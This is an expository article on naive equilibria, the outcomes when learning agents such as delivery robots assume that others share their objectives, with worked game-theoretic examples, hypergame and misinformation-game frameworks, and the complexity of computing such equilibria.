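# Naive equilibria: what happens when learning agents assume that others share their objectives

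## What it means to model others as copies of oneself

In game theory and multi-agent learning, a naive equilibrium is the joint outcome when several agents each assume that the others share their objective, work out what everyone would then do, and carry out their own part. If the objectives differ, each agent plans for a different game from the one being played. The subject has no settled name, and work on it is spread across economics, control theory and machine learning. In *Game-to-Real Gap*, Ferguson, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) study the broader case in which every player plans with its own, possibly wrong, model of the game, and they call even that case "sparsely studied".

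Suppose two delivery robots from different makers meet in a hospital corridor, at a stretch too narrow for both, so one has to back into a doorway. Robot A is carrying a meal, and its maker puts hot meals ahead of everything else. Robot B is carrying linen, and its maker puts clean linen first. Each robot has only met others from its own fleet, which share its priorities, and its software predicts the behavior of any other robot as if that robot shared them too. A computes that the linen should back up, expects B to reach the same result, and drives on. B computes that the meal should back up, expects A to agree, and drives on too, until the two stop nose to nose.

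The scene is invented, but mixed fleets exist. About 100 delivery robots from two companies, Coco and Serve, operate in Chicago, according to *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*, a page from GRASP Lab, the University of Pennsylvania's robotics laboratory. In *Conflict-Based Search as a Protocol*, Veerapaneni, Tang and colleagues (2025) looked for published methods of steering robots with different planners through a shared space and found none. They report that in practice each robot treats the others as moving obstacles and replans when one gets in the way, which takes time and can end in deadlock.

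But a standoff doesn't prove that the agents are mistaken about each other's objectives. In January 2024, two robots delivering for the same British grocery chain blocked each other on a Cambridge street for "a few minutes", apparently over whether to go left or right (Cutler, 2024, *Co-op delivery robot has hilarious 'standoff' on streets*). They presumably had the same objective and lacked only a rule about which side to take. Roboticists call this kind of deadlock a reciprocal dance, and Johnson (2019), in *The Colliding Reciprocal Dance Problem*, traces it to any mutual incompatibility between the agents' models of the interaction.

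### Games, payoffs and equilibria

A game in the technical sense has players (the two robots), actions for each player (drive on or back up) and a payoff for each player at every combination of actions. Control engineers usually write a cost to minimise where economists write a payoff to maximise. Either function is the agent's objective. The corridor might have these payoffs, with A's first:

| | B drives on | B backs up |
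|---|---|---|
| **A drives on** | 0, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **A backs up** | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

An agent's best response is an action that is optimal given what it expects the others to do. If A expects B to back up, its best response is to drive on, which gives it 3 instead of 1. If A expects B to drive on, its best response is to back up, which gives it 2 instead of 0. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the others. Leaving aside strategies that randomise, the corridor has two equilibria, one in which the meal goes first and one in which the linen does. The standoff is not an equilibrium, since either robot would gain by backing up.

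Two optimising robots end up there anyway because each optimises in its subjective game, the game it believes it is in, including the objectives it attributes to the others. A knows its own payoffs and assumes B's are the same. In A's subjective game, letting the meal through first is therefore worth 3 to both robots, and letting the linen through first is worth 2 to both. Both outcomes are equilibria of this game, but two teammates would have no reason to settle for 2, so A drives on. Ferguson and colleagues use the term "conjectured game" for much the same thing, and they also assume that each player knows its own cost function but may be wrong about everyone else's.

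Games also differ in how far the players' interests agree. In a common-interest game, such as two people carrying a piano downstairs, all players rank the outcomes identically. In a constant-sum game, such as chess, one side's gain is the other's loss. Mixed-motive games lie between these. The corridor is one, because both robots do badly in a standoff but they differ on who should go first. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) note in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of a single round, even though both players would earn more from mutual cooperation.

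Self-play means training or testing an agent against copies of itself, as when A's maker tests its robots together in a mock corridor. Cross-play means testing agents from separate training runs together, as when A meets B. The robots' mistake doesn't show up in self-play, because there the belief that others share one's objective is true. A's maker could run a million such tests without its robots ever meeting a machine that puts linen first.

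### Four things an agent may wrongly think it shares

An agent that predicts others by assuming they are like itself can be wrong about their objectives, what they know, how they will decide, and which conventions they learned in training. Naive equilibria come from errors about objectives. The other three kinds of error also matter because they produce similar failures and an observer can easily mistake them for errors about objectives.

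Information is the easiest to separate. Suppose the doorway behind robot A is locked. A has this on its map and its software assumes B has the same map, so A waits for B to back up. B has no record of the lock and waits for A. The two could have identical objectives and still block the corridor. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) probe for assumptions of this sort in negotiations between language model agents. After the talks, they ask an agent what its partner thinks the agent's top priority is. If the answer matches the agent's true priority, which is on a payoff sheet the partner never saw, they count it as an assumption of transparency. That reading is open to some doubt, because in half the design they instructed agents to describe their priorities truthfully, and an agent that has done so has reason to think its partner knows.

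An agent may also expect others to decide as it does, and engineers sometimes design agents to rely on this expectation. A robot that treats its neighbours as passive obstacles picks a velocity that would clear them if they held their course. When two such robots approach head-on, both swerve, find that the straight course is now free, and return to it, and the cycle starts again. Van den Berg, Lin and Manocha removed this oscillation in *Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles for Real-Time Multi-Agent Navigation* (2008) by having each robot make half the correction. Each robot moves to the average of its current velocity and one that would avoid a collision even if the other robot held its course, on the assumption that the other is doing the same. They prove that two robots then avoid both collision and oscillation, provided that they pass on the same side, and that they will pass on the same side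 if each picks the permitted velocity nearest to its current one. The proof relies on each robot changing its velocity by the opposite of the other's change.

Snape, van den Berg and colleagues, however, observe in *Independent Navigation of Multiple Mobile Robots with Hybrid Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles* that a real robot has to favour the velocity that leads toward its goal, which the other robots cannot sense. Two robots that follow the same rule may then pick different sides and fall into a reciprocal dance. They are correct to assume a shared rule, but they still cannot infer a matching decision from it, because the rule depends on each robot's hidden destination. A destination is close to an objective, so the two kinds of error are not sharply distinct.

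Agents' conventions can clash even when they share an objective and know that they share it. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two copies of the language model GPT-3.5 as drivers. One learned the American practice of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned an Indian practice of pulling over to the left. A vision model described road scenes to both. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for base models. The experiment was small and used an old model, but the gap is far too wide to be due to chance. Greater capability alone would not solve the problem, because each convention works perfectly among drivers who follow it.

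The remedy depends on the error. Telling robot A what B's goal is would help in the corridor, but telling the two drivers each other's goals would not help, because both already want the ambulance to get through.

### Two forms of naive belief

A naive belief is the mistaken belief that the other players share one's own objective. It takes two forms, because "the same objective" can mean two things. Hammond and colleagues give the example of two agents who want a prize. Their objectives are symmetric if each wants to win and only one can, and identical if they are on a team that wins or loses the prize together.

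Under the common-payoff belief, an agent thinks that the others want the same outcomes as it does. Robot A made this mistake in the corridor. Under the same-type belief, an agent thinks that each of the others has the same payoff function as it does, but applied to that agent's own role. If it wants the prize for itself, it assumes that the others want the prize for themselves. If robot A had held the same-type belief, it would have correctly assumed that B preferred to go first. A would then have been planning for the actual game, but it still would not have known which of the two equilibria to play.

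The same-type belief causes harm when the agents' payoff functions differ in kind. Suppose the robots share a charging bay, and each can leave once it has enough charge or stay until its battery is full.

| | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both leave early | 2 | 3 |
| Only A leaves early | 0 | 2 |
| Only B leaves early | 3 | 0 |
| Both stay | 1 | 1 |

Robot B does best when both robots leave early. Robot A has the incentives of a Prisoner's Dilemma, so it does best by staying, whatever B does. If B assumes that A shares its payoffs, it concludes that A also prefers to leave early as long as B does, so B leaves early. A stays and gets 3, while B gets 0. If B had known A's payoffs, it would have stayed too and got 1. A benefits from B's mistake and has no reason to correct it.

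The same-type belief can also lead an agent to expect conflict where there is little. A job candidate who cares most about salary, and who thinks the employer does too, will prepare for a fight over it. But the employer may care far more about the start date and would gladly trade one for the other. Psychologists have documented a related mistake, the incompatibility bias, which Li and colleagues describe as well replicated. Negotiators with this bias assume opposed interests on an issue where both sides want the same thing. This is the reverse of the common-payoff belief, and it is evidence against the view that people overestimate agreement by default. In Li and colleagues' experiment, language models reading a fixed transcript identified a negotiator's top priority more often when the models' private payoffs happened to match that negotiator's.

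Using oneself as a model of others need not involve either belief. *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes agents that predict a partner with their own decision-making network but don't assume they know the partner's goal. The network takes a goal as one of its inputs. The agent watches the partner's moves and searches for the goal that would make its own network most likely to produce them. It assumes that the partner acts as the agent itself would if it had the partner's goal. Robot A could have used such a method to infer from B's failure to back up that B does not put meals first.

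### Miscoordination

Hammond and colleagues classify failures of cooperation by the agents' objectives. They define miscoordination as the failure of agents with one clear, shared goal to coordinate their actions to reach it. This definition requires the agents to have identical preferences over outcomes, and they measure the failure by how far the agents fall short of the shared optimum. In mixed-motive settings, they use "conflict" for any outcome that could be better for some agent without being worse for another.

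By that scheme, the standoff in the corridor is a conflict. But it differs from the usual examples of conflict, such as warfare or the depletion of a common resource, because both robots are trying to play a team game. In the usual examples, selfish incentives can do harm even if everyone understands everyone else's interests perfectly. Hammond and colleagues allow that miscoordination can occur when objectives overlap substantially but are not quite identical. For naive equilibria, it makes sense to go further and drop the requirement of a shared objective. Miscoordination is then a loss that arises because the agents' actions do not fit together, even though a better joint action was available to all of them.

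Agents with different objectives have no single best outcome, so miscoordination in this broader sense has to be judged against outcomes that every agent would prefer. The standoff counts because it gives each robot 0, while either order of passing would give each at least 2. The charging bay does not count. B loses there through its naive belief, but A gets its maximum, so no other outcome is better for both. This broader kind of miscoordination can also occur without a naive belief. Two robots with perfect knowledge of the corridor payoffs could still both drive on, each expecting the other to give way.

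### Other uses of the word "naive"

In the machine learning literature, a naive learner is usually one that ignores the learning of others, rather than one that assumes they share its objectives. The usage goes back at least to *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), and *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) states the underlying assumption that the other agents are part of the environment and do not change between episodes. At each step, the learner shifts its parameters slightly in the direction that raises its return against the others' current behaviour. Weis and colleagues still contrast naive learners with "learning-aware" agents, which anticipate how others will adapt and try to steer them. A naive learner in this sense need not hold any belief about what the others want.

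In the minority game, a toy model of a market, naive agents ignore their own effect on the total. Each of many agents chooses one of two actions, such as buying or selling, and those in the minority win. In *Exact solution of a modified El Farol's bar problem*, by Marsili, Challet and Zecchina, naive agents score the strategies they did not use as if using them would have left the total unchanged. Suppose 51 of 101 traders buy and 50 sell. A naive buyer concludes that selling would have won, but if that buyer had sold, there would have been 51 sellers, and the buyer would still have been in the majority. Although one trader's effect on the total shrinks as the market grows, Marsili and colleagues show that, with many agents, even an infinitesimal allowance for this effect reduces the market's fluctuations by a finite amount.

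*Naive Analytics Equilibrium* (Berman and Heller, 2021) studies firms that misread their sales data. In its worked example, two firms sell competing products, and staff tend to offer discounts on slow days. An analyst who overlooks this underestimates how much discounts raise sales, and therefore how much customers care about price. When the estimated price sensitivity is 60 per cent of the true value, prices settle at 25 instead of 17 and each firm's profit rises from 277 to 375. Each firm earns more with a naive analyst whether or not its rival also has one, so the error can persist. The error is about customers and involves no assumption about the rival's objective.

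*Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State* (2018) already uses the phrase "naive equilibrium" to describe agents in a network who estimate a changing quantity from their neighbours' actions but ignore the correlations among those actions. The agents learn poorly as a result.

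## Equilibria in which each player solves its own version of the game

The corridor standoff is an example of a more general setup. There is one true game, and each player has a subjective version of it that may be wrong. Each player finds a Nash equilibrium of its subjective game, which specifies a strategy for every player, and plays its own strategy from that equilibrium. The true game determines the payoffs from the resulting joint action.

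Varsos, Papamichail and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptation Procedure in Misinformation Games*, give the construction a notation. A misinformation game is a list ⟨G⁰, G¹, …, Gⁿ⟩, where G⁰ is the actual game among n players and Gⁱ is the game as player i sees it. A "natural misinformed equilibrium" is any combination of strategies, one per player, in which each player i's strategy belongs to some Nash equilibrium of Gⁱ. The subjective games can be wrong in any way, so a player might overlook an opponent or imagine an action that doesn't exist. But Varsos and colleagues show how to add dummy players and unattractive actions until the games differ only in their payoffs, without changing how anyone plays.

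The naive equilibrium is the special case in which each player i builds Gⁱ by assigning its own objective to every player. Under the common-payoff belief, i sets every other player's payoff at each joint action equal to its own. Under the same-type belief, i swaps the roles before copying its payoffs, so with two players Gⁱ is symmetric, meaning that the players could trade places without changing the game.

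The idea that each player has its own game is older than this notation. *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) traces it to Bennett's 1977 work on "hypergames". In a first-level hypergame, the players see different games and none of them knows it. In a second-level hypergame, at least one player knows that others may see a different game. *Hypergame Rationalisability* (Trencsenyi, 2025) adds that a player in a first-level hypergame attributes its own preferences to the others, which is the naive belief. The paper does not make it quite clear which form of the belief it means. Its formula equates the players' rankings of joint actions, as in the common-payoff form, but in its Prisoner's Dilemma example each player's favourite outcome is the one where it defects alone, as in the same-type form.

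Trencsenyi also distinguishes strong from weak hypergame Nash equilibria. A joint action is a strong equilibrium if it is a Nash equilibrium of every player's subjective game. It is a weak equilibrium if each player's own action is part of some equilibrium of that player's subjective game, whatever the others do. A naive equilibrium only has to be weak. The corridor standoff is not strong, because neither robot's subjective game has an equilibrium in which both drive on.

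### Existence and number

Nash's theorem guarantees at least one equilibrium in every game with finitely many players and actions, provided that players may randomise. Each player therefore has at least one equilibrium strategy in its own subjective game, so at least one natural misinformed equilibrium exists, as Varsos, Flouris and Bitsaki (2023) note in *Noisy Games*. Rock-paper-scissors, for example, has no equilibrium without randomising. Early work on hypergames only ranked outcomes, and an average over ranks means little, so Sasaki, Kobayashi and Kijima extended the theory to numerical payoffs and randomised strategies in *Mixed Extension of Hypergames and Its Applications to Inspection Games*.

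Nash's theorem isn't needed to prove that a player's subjective game has an equilibrium if the player believes that everyone receives the same payoff. The joint action with the highest payoff in the player's table is an equilibrium of that game, because nobody could gain by departing from it.

A natural misinformed equilibrium need not be unique. When a player's subjective game has several equilibria, that player has several strategies to choose from, and since the players choose separately, every combination of their choices counts as a natural misinformed equilibrium. This is true even if all the players know the true game perfectly. If that game has two equilibria, one player may play its part in the first while another plays its part in the second, and the result satisfies the definition although nobody is misinformed. We therefore can't blame a bad outcome on a naive belief without knowing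 which equilibrium each player was aiming for.

### Battle of the sexes

Game theorists use the battle of the sexes as the standard example of two people who want to be together but disagree about where. Suppose Ana prefers the opera, Ben prefers football, and each must choose without speaking to the other. Ana's payoff is listed first.

| | Ben goes to the opera | Ben goes to the football |
|---|---|---|
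| **Ana goes to the opera** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ana goes to the football** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Under the common-payoff belief, Ana thinks an evening together at the opera is worth 2 to both of them and an evening together at the football is worth 1 to both. A team with those payoffs would clearly choose the opera, so Ana goes there, expecting to get 2. Ben reasons the same way about the football and goes there, so each ends up alone with a payoff of 0.

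To see what they would get with correct beliefs, let p be the probability that Ana goes to the opera and q the probability that Ben does. Ana earns 2q on average at the opera and 1 − q at the football. She is willing to randomise only if these are equal, which gives q = 1/3. Ben earns p on average at the opera and 2(1 − p) at the football, and these are equal when p = 2/3. In this mixed Nash equilibrium, each player averages 2/3. They meet at the opera with probability 2/9, meet at the football with probability 2/9, and miss each other with probability 5/9.

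So the naive belief lowers each friend's payoff by 2/3 compared with the equilibrium in which both randomise. That equilibrium is a poor one, since each friend would get at least 1 if they met at either venue. The game also has two Nash equilibria in which neither randomises, one at each venue. If the friends always met at the opera, Ana would get 2 and Ben would get 1, so compared with that equilibrium, the naive belief lowers Ana's payoff by 2 and Ben's by 1.

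The derivation also assumed that each player aims for the equilibrium it thinks is best for everyone. The definition doesn't require this, and the mismatch doesn't follow without it. Ana's subjective game has a second equilibrium, in which both go to the football for a payoff of 1 each, and Ben's has a second one in which both go to the opera. The definition therefore also allows Ana to choose the football and Ben the opera, so all four cells of the table are naive equilibria. The assumption is mild under the common-payoff belief, because a player who thinks that both rank the equilibria identically has little reason to expect any but the best one.

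The result of a same-type belief depends on how the actions are described. If they are "opera" and "football", Ana attributes her own payoff function to Ben and concludes that he likes opera, so the two forms of naive belief coincide. If they are "my favourite" and "the other's favourite", she concludes that Ben prefers his own favourite, which is true. The payoffs are the same under both descriptions, so a same-type belief is not fully specified until one says which features of an action carry over from one player to the other. In the corridor the actions were "drive on" and "back up", which is why the same-type belief was correct there.

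### Expected and realised payoffs

In *Noisy Games*, Varsos and colleagues distinguish two payoff functions. The misinformed payoff function gives what a player would receive according to another player's version of the game, and the actual payoff function gives what the player does receive. At the naive equilibrium, Ana expects both friends to get 2, but both get 0. Ana attributes the wrong payoff to Ben and wrongly predicts what Ben will do. Only the second error hurts Ana, because Ana's own payoffs are all correct in the subjective game.

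Their running example is a battle of the sexes with payoffs of 3 and 2, played by two robots that receive the payoff table over a channel that adds random noise to every number, so a robot may be wrong about its own payoffs as well as the other's. This noise sometimes leaves the robots' behaviour unchanged. A naive belief, by contrast, is a systematic error in which each player always believes the other's preferences are the same as its own.

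Varsos and colleagues measure the overall damage with the Price of Misinformation, which is the highest total payoff possible in the true game divided by the total at the worst natural misinformed equilibrium. The established Price of Anarchy divides by the total at the worst Nash equilibrium instead. For Ana and Ben, the highest total is 3 and the mixed Nash equilibrium yields 4/3, so the Price of Anarchy is 2.25. The Price of Misinformation is infinite because the mismatch yields 0.

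The Price of Misinformation can also be the lower of the two, which means that mistaken players do better in total than informed ones, though an individual player can still do worse. When robot B's naive belief led it to leave the charging bay early by mistake, the two robots' combined payoff rose from 2 to 3, but B's own payoff fell from 1 to 0.

### Two agents with different targets

The battle of the sexes depends on a choice among equilibria, and an example with continuous actions avoids this. Suppose two delivery robots are choosing where to wait along a street. Each wants to be near its own next customer, but they share a radio link that weakens with distance, so each also wants to be near the other. Robot i waits at position uᵢ, its customer is at tᵢ, and its cost is

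Jᵢ = (uᵢ − tᵢ)² + k(uᵢ − uⱼ)²

where uⱼ is the other robot's position and k > 0 is the weight on staying close. The customers are a distance T apart.

Under the common-payoff belief, robot 1 thinks that both robots want to minimise J₁. Both terms are squares, so the lowest possible cost is 0, and the robots reach it only if both wait at t₁. Robot 1 therefore goes to t₁ and expects robot 2 to be there. Robot 2 goes to t₂ for the same reason. Each robot is exactly on its target, so the first term of its cost is 0, but the robots are T apart, so each has a cost of kT².

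Robot 1 also chooses t₁ under the same-type belief if it assumes that robot 2 wants to be near t₁ too. Each robot's best response is then a weighted average of t₁ and the other's position, and the two positions are consistent only if both are t₁. The subjective game has only one equilibrium under either form of naive belief, so the prediction needs no extra assumption here.

For the Nash equilibrium of the true game, differentiate each robot's cost with respect to its own position, holding the other's fixed, and set the result to zero:

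(u₁ − t₁) + k(u₁ − u₂) = 0

(u₂ − t₂) + k(u₂ − u₁) = 0

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives (1 + 2k)(u₁ − u₂) = t₁ − t₂, so the robots wait T/(1 + 2k) apart. Each equation also shows that a robot's distance from its own target is k times the distance between the robots, or kT/(1 + 2k). Squaring these distances and putting them into the cost gives

Jᵢ = [k²T² + kT²]/(1 + 2k)² = k(k + 1)T²/(1 + 2k)²

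With k = 1 and T = 2, each robot's cost is 4 at the naive equilibrium and 8/9, or about 0.89, at the Nash equilibrium. The positions that minimise the robots' combined cost are T/(1 + 4k) apart and give each robot a cost of kT²/(1 + 4k), which is 0.80 here. In the table, the customers are at −1 and 1.

| | Positions | Cost each robot expects | Cost each robot pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive equilibrium | −1 and 1 | 0 | 4 |
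| Nash equilibrium | −1/3 and 1/3 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Lowest combined cost | −1/5 and 1/5 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Nearly all of the loss comes from the mistaken belief. Two informed but selfish robots come within 0.09 of the best they could do together, while two naive robots, each trying to act as a good teammate, have a cost five times the minimum. The ratio of the naive cost to the Nash cost is (1 + 2k)²/(1 + k), which depends only on k, the measure of how much the robots need each other. At k = 0.1 the naive cost is about 31 per cent higher than the Nash cost, and at k = 10 it is about 40 times as high. Ferguson and colleagues study losses from wrong models of the game more generally and call them the game-to-real gap.

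The example also shows why "equilibrium" is a slightly misleading word here. The only equilibrium of robot 1's subjective game is at t₁, and the only equilibrium of robot 2's is at t₂, so no joint action is an equilibrium of both games and no strong hypergame Nash equilibrium exists. *Hypergames and Cyber-Physical Security for Control Systems* (2018) also assembles a solution from each player's own part, but calls it stable only if each player correctly predicts the other's action. The "subjective Nash equilibrium" in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) has a similar condition. A player may be wrong about situations that never arise, but its beliefs must fit everything it observes in play. The waiting robots meet neither condition once they look for each other. Their naive equilibrium is a prediction for a single encounter, or for the first of several. What happens in later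 encounters depends on how the robots explain the surprise.

### The difficulty of computing one

Finding a naive equilibrium is trivial in a two-by-two table but can be very hard in a large game. Varsos and colleagues conclude that computing a natural misinformed equilibrium is PPAD-complete, because it amounts to computing a Nash equilibrium of each subjective game.

Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou explain the term "PPAD-complete" in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*. Computer scientists usually show that a problem is hard by proving it NP-complete, but such proofs rely on the possibility that no solution exists, and a Nash equilibrium always exists. Problems in the class PPAD always have a solution because, in a directed graph, if one node has unequal numbers of arrows in and out, some other node must too. In the basic problem of the class, we are given one end of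 a path in an enormous graph and a rule for finding any node's neighbours, and the task is to find another end. Following the path would work, but it may be exponentially long. Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, which means that every problem in the class can be reduced to it, so a fast method for finding equilibria would also give a fast method for all the others.

An agent needs only its own part of an equilibrium, but in a two-player game, finding that part is not much easier than finding the whole equilibrium. Once one player's part is known, linear programming quickly finds a matching part for the other.

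How hard it is to find an equilibrium, however, depends greatly on the form of the naive belief. The same-type belief produces symmetric games, in which finding an equilibrium where both players use the same strategy is still PPAD-complete, according to *Settling Some Open Problems on 2-Player Symmetric Nash Equilibria* (2014). Under the common-payoff belief, an agent can look for the largest number in its payoff table, which takes no longer than reading the table. Varsos and colleagues' conclusion, which holds for misinformation games in general, doesn't carry over to this case. The problem becomes harder if the agent requires both players to use the same strategy, as it might if it took the other for an exact copy of itself. Ghosh and Hollender (2024) prove in *The Complexity of Symmetric Bimatrix Games with Common Payoffs* that finding such an equilibrium is complete for CLS, a class within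 PPAD that also has no known fast method.

Even approximate equilibria can be hard to find. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026), by Deng, Li and colleagues, shows that for any tolerance short of accepting all strategies, there is a fixed number of players at which no polynomial-time method can find an approximate equilibrium. The hard cases are symmetric games in which every payoff is 0 or 1. The result assumes that the path problem takes close to exponential time, which is the PPAD version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. OpenAI and Anthropic have recently published refutations of the original hypothesis, which concerns a logic problem. Deng and colleagues point out that the reported savings in running time don't directly contradict the PPAD version, which already allows for savings of that size.

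Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou argue that an equilibrium nobody can compute is a poor prediction of what people will do. By that argument, the naive equilibrium is a more credible prediction when agents see each other as teammates than when they see each other as rivals of the same type.

### Bayesian games

Economists usually model ignorance of other people's objectives with Bayesian games, which Harsanyi introduced in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players* (1967). Each player knows its own type, which includes its objective, but not the other players' types. All players start with the same prior, which assigns a probability to every combination of types, and each updates it after learning its own type. Varsos and colleagues distinguish these players, who know they lack information, from misinformed players, who don't realize they lack it.

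The two frameworks differ in the shared prior rather than in what they can express, since Sasaki and Kijima (2012) show in *Hypergames and Bayesian games* that any hypergame can be rewritten as a Bayesian game. Suppose Ana and Ben had a common prior that gave some probability, however small, to the true combination, in which Ana prefers opera and Ben prefers football. After learning that she prefers opera, Ana would still give some probability to Ben preferring football, whereas a naive Ana gives it none. A Bayesian version of the naive game therefore needs either different priors for the two players or a common prior that gives the true combination zero probability.

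Suppose instead that each friend is equally likely to prefer either venue, independently of the other, and both know this. Then there is an equilibrium in which each goes to their own favourite. An opera lover averages 1 by going to the opera, where the other turns up half the time, and would average 1/2 at the football. When their tastes differ, the Bayesian friends miss each other, as the naive ones do. But the Bayesian friends knew this would happen half the time, so their average payoff is what they expected.

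The waiting robots would also behave differently if they were Bayesian. Let each customer be at −1 or 1 with equal probability, independently, and keep k = 1. Neither robot knows where the other's customer is, but by symmetry the other robot's average position is 0. A robot's best response is halfway between its own customer and that average, so it waits at −1/2 or 1/2. If the customers are at opposite ends, each robot's loss is (1/2)² + 1² = 1.25, compared with 4 for a naive robot. The Bayesian robots have no more information about each other's customers than the naive robots do, but they avoid most of this loss by allowing for the possibility that the customers are in different places. When the customers are in the same place, each Bayesian robot has a loss of 0.25 and a naive robot has none. Averaged over both cases, the loss is 0.75 for a Bayesian robot and 2 for a naive one.

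## How the loss depends on the difference between objectives

In the example of the two robots waiting along a street, the loss from assuming shared objectives was proportional to the square of the distance between their customers. If the customers were ten times closer together, the loss would be a hundred times smaller. In some games, like this one, agents whose objectives are nearly identical can safely treat them as identical, but this isn't true of every game. In some games, the mistake even leaves everyone better off.

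### The game-to-real gap

Ferguson and colleagues measure the damage by comparing what an agent gets with what it expected. Let u⁽ⁱ⁾ be the equilibrium that player i finds in its conjectured game, which is their term for its subjective game, and let u° be the joint action that results when every player carries out its own part. Player i, whose cost function is Jᵢ, then has a game-to-real gap of

Jᵢ(u°) − Jᵢ(u⁽ⁱ⁾)

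An agent with inflated expectations can have a large gap and still do better than it would have with correct beliefs, so the gap does not measure harm. The gap is negative if the others' unexpected behaviour helps the agent.

Ferguson and colleagues calculate the gap for network games with quadratic costs. When each action is a single number, player i's cost is

Jᵢ(u) = ½uᵢ² − uᵢ(Σⱼ Pᵢⱼuⱼ + εᵢ)

Suppose each shop on a street chooses how much effort uᵢ to put into attracting visitors. The effort costs ½uᵢ². Whatever the neighbours do, each unit of effort brings in εᵢ, which Ferguson and colleagues call an external shock. Each unit brings in more if the neighbours make an effort too, and the weight Pᵢⱼ measures how much shop j's effort adds.

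Setting the derivative with respect to uᵢ to zero gives the best response, uᵢ = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼuⱼ + εᵢ. At a Nash equilibrium this holds for every player at once, so u = Pu + ε, and therefore

u = (I − P)⁻¹ε

where I is the identity matrix. Player i puts its own beliefs about P and ε into this formula and plays the i-th entry of the answer.

The inverse of I − P accounts for feedback between shops. If the weights are not too large, it equals I + P + P² + …, where the first term is each shop's own incentive, the second is its response to its neighbours' incentives, the third is its response to their responses, and so on. If each round of responses is nearly as large as the one before, the total is very large. I − P is then close to singular, meaning close to a matrix with no inverse, and a small disagreement about ε or P becomes a large disagreement about what everyone will do.

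Players in the paper disagree about the shocks εⱼ and the interaction weights Pⱼₖ. These appear only in player j's cost function, so a player who has them wrong is wrong about j's objective, even though some of the paper's examples, such as sensor readings and price forecasts, sound more like differences in information.

Ferguson and colleagues prove that for any disagreement, however small, there are games in which the gap is arbitrarily large. Their constructions do not use naive beliefs, though. Their example for shocks has three players in a ring. All three have the same shock, but each thinks the other two have a larger one, which is the reverse of a naive belief. Their example for interaction weights produces a large gap for one of the three players and no gap for the other two.

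The same-type belief can have the same effect, as a version of the model with two shops shows. Let both interaction weights be g, between 0 and 1, and let the shocks be 1 for shop 1 and 1 − d for shop 2. Shop 1 assumes that shop 2's shock is also 1, so it expects both shops to choose an effort of 1/(1 − g), and it chooses that itself. Shop 2 assumes that both shocks are 1 − d and chooses (1 − d)/(1 − g). Its effort is therefore d/(1 − g) lower than shop 1 expected. Each missing unit costs shop 1 g times its own effort, so shop 1's gap is

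gd/(1 − g)²

With d = 0.01, the two shocks differ by only 1 per cent. In the table, a shop's benefit is the negative of its cost, so a shop that makes no effort has a benefit of 0.

| Interaction weight g | Benefit shop 1 expects | Shop 1's gap | Shop 1's loss compared with the true Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.007 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 0.9 | 0.43 |
| 0.99 | 5,000 | 99 | 49 |

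As g approaches 1, the gap and the benefit that shop 1 expects both grow without limit. The gap as a share of that benefit is 2gd, which never exceeds 2 per cent here. In any network with non-negative weights, if all the players know the weights and their only mistake is to attribute their own shocks to the others, a player's gap as a share of its expected benefit is at most twice the largest proportional difference between its shock and anyone else's. In the ring of three, this share shrinks toward zero while the gap itself grows. So "arbitrarily large" is correct, but nearly identical players in these examples cannot lose most of the benefit they expect.

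Shop 2 gains most of what shop 1 loses. At g = 0.9, shop 1 loses 0.43 and shop 2 gains 0.42 compared with the equilibrium they would reach with correct beliefs. Shop 2 benefits because shop 1 works harder than it would if it knew that shop 2 was less keen.

The common-payoff belief gives no prediction in this model unless effort has an upper limit. Shop 1's cost function leaves out the cost of shop 2's effort, so if shop 1 thinks shop 2 wants to minimise that same function, it will expect shop 2 to work without limit.

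### Which errors matter most

An agent that can investigate only some of the others needs to know which errors about their objectives would cause the greatest loss. The usual guide in a network is Bonacich centrality, which adds up the strength of all the paths from a node to the rest of the network. Ferguson and colleagues show that choosing the agent with the highest centrality can mean investigating the wrong one.

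They define a measure for each pair of players, the Shock Misspecification Centrality, as 𝓑ᵢⱼ = LᵢᵀPᵢⱼLⱼ, where Lᵢ is player i's row of (I − P)⁻¹. If the players disagree only about shocks, player i's gap is exactly

Σⱼ ε⁽ⁱ⁾ᵀ𝓑ᵢⱼ(ε⁽ⁱ⁾ − ε⁽ʲ⁾)

with the sum taken over all the other players. When actions are single numbers, each term in the sum is player i's own action, times the weight of j's influence on i, times the amount by which i overestimated j's action. A player can therefore have a gap without being wrong about its neighbour's objective. It's enough for the two of them to disagree about some third player to whom the neighbour responds.

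In the paper's example of ten players, player 4 wrongly believes that one of the shocks is 2, while everyone else believes that all of them are 1. If the error concerns player 5, who has the highest Bonacich centrality at 5.00, player 4's gap is 3.111. If it concerns player 3, whose centrality is 3.75, the gap is 3.783. The second gap is only about 22 per cent larger, but it means that player 4 should investigate player 3 before player 5, the reverse of their order by centrality.

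Ferguson and colleagues also give an upper limit on the gap. The limit is proportional to the size of the disagreement and inversely proportional to the square of the smallest singular value of I − P. That singular value is the smallest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector, and for the two shops it is 1 − g. Shop 1's gap is exactly half the limit, so a naive belief can produce a gap within a factor of two of the worst case.

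### Plans that agents revise at every step

Many controllers plan a few steps ahead, make one move, observe the result and plan again. Yıldırım, Collins and Ferguson (2026) show in *Stability Despite Misalignment* that, when the agent's model is wrong, this replanning can make a stable system unstable, even though the agent keeps observing the actual state.

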